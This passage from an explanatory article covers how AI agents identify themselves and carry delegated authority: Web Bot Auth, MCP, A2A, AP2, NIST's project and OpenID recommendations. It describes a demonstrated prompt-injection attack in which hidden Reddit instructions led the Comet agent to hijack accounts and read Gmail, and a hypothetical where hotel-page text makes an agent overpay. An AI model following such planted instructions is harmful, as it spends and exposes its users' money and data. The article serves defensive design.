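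Web Bot Auth is the protocol that most directly addresses Amazon's original complaint. The agent's software signs the name of the site it is visiting and a short validity period. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and network companies such as Cloudflare can verify the signatures for websites. Amazon's cloud division also supports the protocol. The specification was still an IETF draft in early 2026.

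The signature identifies the operator, so a shop learns that a request came from OpenAI's agent but not which customer sent it or what that customer approved. Signing would also be awkward to add to Comet, because anyone who downloaded the browser could try to extract a private key shared by every copy. Each copy would need its own key, or Perplexity's servers would have to produce the signatures.

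The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools such as calendars and databases. Before a tool's login server gives an agent program access, it must identify the program, since a fake one could use a familiar name to win the user's approval. Since November 2025, MCP's specification has recommended that a program use a web address as its identifier. The login server downloads a description of the program from that address, and only someone who controls the website should be able to publish it there.

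This works less well for programs on the user's computer, which receive the login result at a local address. Another program on the same machine can claim the same identifier and listen at that address. A developer can add a signing key to the description, but MCP doesn't require one, and it lets services leave out authorisation. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, though that figure doesn't show how many used the new identifiers.

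Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which agents from different companies give each other work. Each agent publishes a card with its name, provider, skills and contact address. The provider can sign the card so that others can detect changes to it. The signature proves who made the claims about the agent's skills but not that they are true, as with a listing in ERC-8004.

The Linux Foundation, which maintains A2A, counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026. Signing remains optional, so an organisation can support A2A without signing anything.

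The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, uses purchase mandates to record what the user agreed to buy. If the user is present, the merchant signs the cart's contents and price, and the user then signs the same cart with a key on their device. If the agent will buy something later, the user signs limits in advance, such as a product type and maximum price. The companies that process the payment also receive a signed record showing that an agent took part.

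Google announced AP2 with more than 60 companies, but announcing support is much easier than changing a checkout system. In *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026. Of the payment protocols they examined, they rated the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe developed with the blockchain company Tempo, as the most mature. Agents could therefore pay before most shops had a standard way to check what the agents' users wanted.

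### NIST's project and the OpenID response

NIST has so far focused on applying existing standards to agents. Its February 2026 concept paper lists MCP and OAuth, the family of login standards that includes RFC 8693, among the candidates for a practical demonstration. In the paper, NIST requests comments on how to identify agents, limit their powers, record their actions and reduce the damage from prompt injection. NIST also opened a separate, broader request for information on agent security in January.

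The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) came from a group of identity specialists at technology companies, banks and security firms. They consider credential sharing the most pressing threat. Members of the group had seen private equity firms let agents examine possible mergers while logged in as partners, and insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs recorded the agents' actions as the people's own, so if something goes wrong, investigators can't tell whether the person or the agent was responsible.

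The group's most important recommendation, which NIST also makes, is that agents have their own identities. The group also wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes. Some companies were storing tokens that lasted four months. A thief who steals one at a random point in its life can use it for two months on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token.

Short-lived tokens also make it easier to withdraw an agent's access, because the login server only has to stop issuing new ones. Static API keys don't expire this way, and the group wants companies to treat them as obsolete. In March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still required API keys for direct access to most of their models.

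Even with good tokens, a service still has to decide whose signatures to accept. The group reports that companies often do this with manually compiled lists and unsigned descriptions of agents, which suggests that features such as signed agent cards were not yet widely used. It proposes OpenID Federation, in which a trusted organisation signs statements about its members. For example, a shop that trusts an industry association could accept an agent from any travel company the association vouches for. The shop then doesn't have to investigate each company, but a careless association could expose every shop that relies on it.

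NIST's demonstration won't solve the central problem in the Amazon case any time soon, because it starts with companies' own agents and Comet came from outside Amazon.

### Stolen keys and long chains

A service can make stolen access tokens harder to use by tying each one to a private key and requiring the agent to provide a fresh signature with every request. A copied token is then useless without the key, but an attacker who controls the agent's computer may also be able to use the key. The OpenID group recommends keeping keys in protected hardware, which prevents an attacker from copying them but not from using them while in control of the computer.

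Large operators' keys are especially valuable to thieves. If an operator signs the requests of a million agents with one Web Bot Auth key, anyone who steals the key can pass off any program as one of those agents until the operator replaces the key and websites stop accepting the old one. The thief would still need a customer's login to place an order in that customer's account.

Chains of agents create a different problem. Suppose Maria's assistant asks a travel agent to arrange a trip, the travel agent uses a booking agent, and the booking agent contacts an airline's agent. According to the OpenID group, the final service may receive only the last agent's name, with nothing to identify Maria or the agents in between.

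RFC 8693 allows a token to list earlier actors inside the "act" field. But services following the standard must base access decisions only on the main fields and the current actor, and treat the earlier actors as informational only. An airline following the standard could therefore accept a request from the travel agent it has banned if the request comes through the booking agent. The token also can't show an agent that passed on the work without reporting itself.

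Narrowing the authority at each step also matters more in a long chain. If Maria lets her assistant spend $500 on a trip, the assistant might let the booking agent spend $300 on a flight. If the assistant forwards its own token instead, the booking agent can spend the full $500. Agents can also accumulate powers from several sources. One that can act for both an email agent and a payment agent might find an invoice, change it and pay it, although nobody intended one agent to be able to do all three.

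### When an agent misuses valid authority

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write files in a protected directory. A user without that permission asked it to save output under the name of the system's billing file. The system correctly checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, which destroyed the company's billing records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's request.

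Agents are easier to confuse, since almost any text they read can influence what they do. *Educated Guesswork* describes a demonstration by Brave, another browser company, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. Using instructions hidden on the page, the attacker took over the user's Perplexity account and obtained email from their Gmail account. Both services had received requests from a browser in which the real user was logged in.

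Delegation could have limited this attack. An agent with a token that only allowed it to read Reddit would have had no access to Gmail, even if it had followed every malicious instruction on the page. Software outside the model enforces this limit, so the protection works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

But a limited token doesn't help when the task requires the power that the attacker wants to use. A shopping agent has to read product pages, which sellers write, and place orders. If a seller uses a page to persuade the agent to buy the wrong keyboard, the token still permits the order.

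Signed limits reduce the possible loss. Suppose Maria authorises an agent to book a hotel room for up to $250. One hotel offers a suitable room for $140, but hidden instructions on another hotel's page cause the agent to pay $249 there. Maria loses $109, even though the booking satisfies the mandate and every signature is valid. A lower limit would reduce the loss but might also prevent the agent from finding any room on a busy night.

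Maria could avoid this by approving the final booking herself. But she would then have to check whether there was a cheaper room, which is part of the work she wanted the agent to do. If she approves without checking, her signature proves that she authorised this booking, but not that she would have wanted it if she had known about the cheaper room.

### What services have to enforce

Delegation can work even if the agent is dishonest, because the service checks a signed token. The agent can lie about whom it represents and what it is allowed to do, but it can't change the token without invalidating the signature. This protection disappears if the agent also has the user's password, cookie or signing key, since it can then ignore its token and act as the user. Secure storage that hides the password but gives the agent a full login session has the same problem.

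Services also have to refuse agents that don't identify themselves. Otherwise an operator that dislikes the limits on its signed agent can send an unsigned one that looks like a person. Amazon's repeated attempts to block Comet suggest that services can't reliably recognise these agents by their behaviour, and CAPTCHAs no longer solve the problem either.

Protecting the actions that matter is more practical. A shop could let anyone with a login session browse and fill a cart, but require a signature from a key on the customer's phone before it accepts payment or changes the delivery address. The phone would show the exact order and unlock the key only with a fingerprint. The shop wouldn't have to know who filled the cart, and an agent without access to the phone couldn't complete the purchase. Customers who want an agent to buy things while they sleep could sign limits in advance and accept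 the remaining risk.

Neither arrangement limits how many principals one party can create. If a person with 100 customer accounts gave each account its own agent, every token would correctly identify a different account.

Delegation would have helped the buyer who turned up at Matt Robb's house if Facebook had used it and shown both names. The message at the door would have come from "Muse for Matt Robb", and the buyer could have guessed that there might be nobody there. But Robb had asked Muse to handle the sale, so a valid token could also have authorized the message that disclosed his address. To prevent that, Facebook would have had to make sharing an address a separate permission, and Robb would have had to refuse it.
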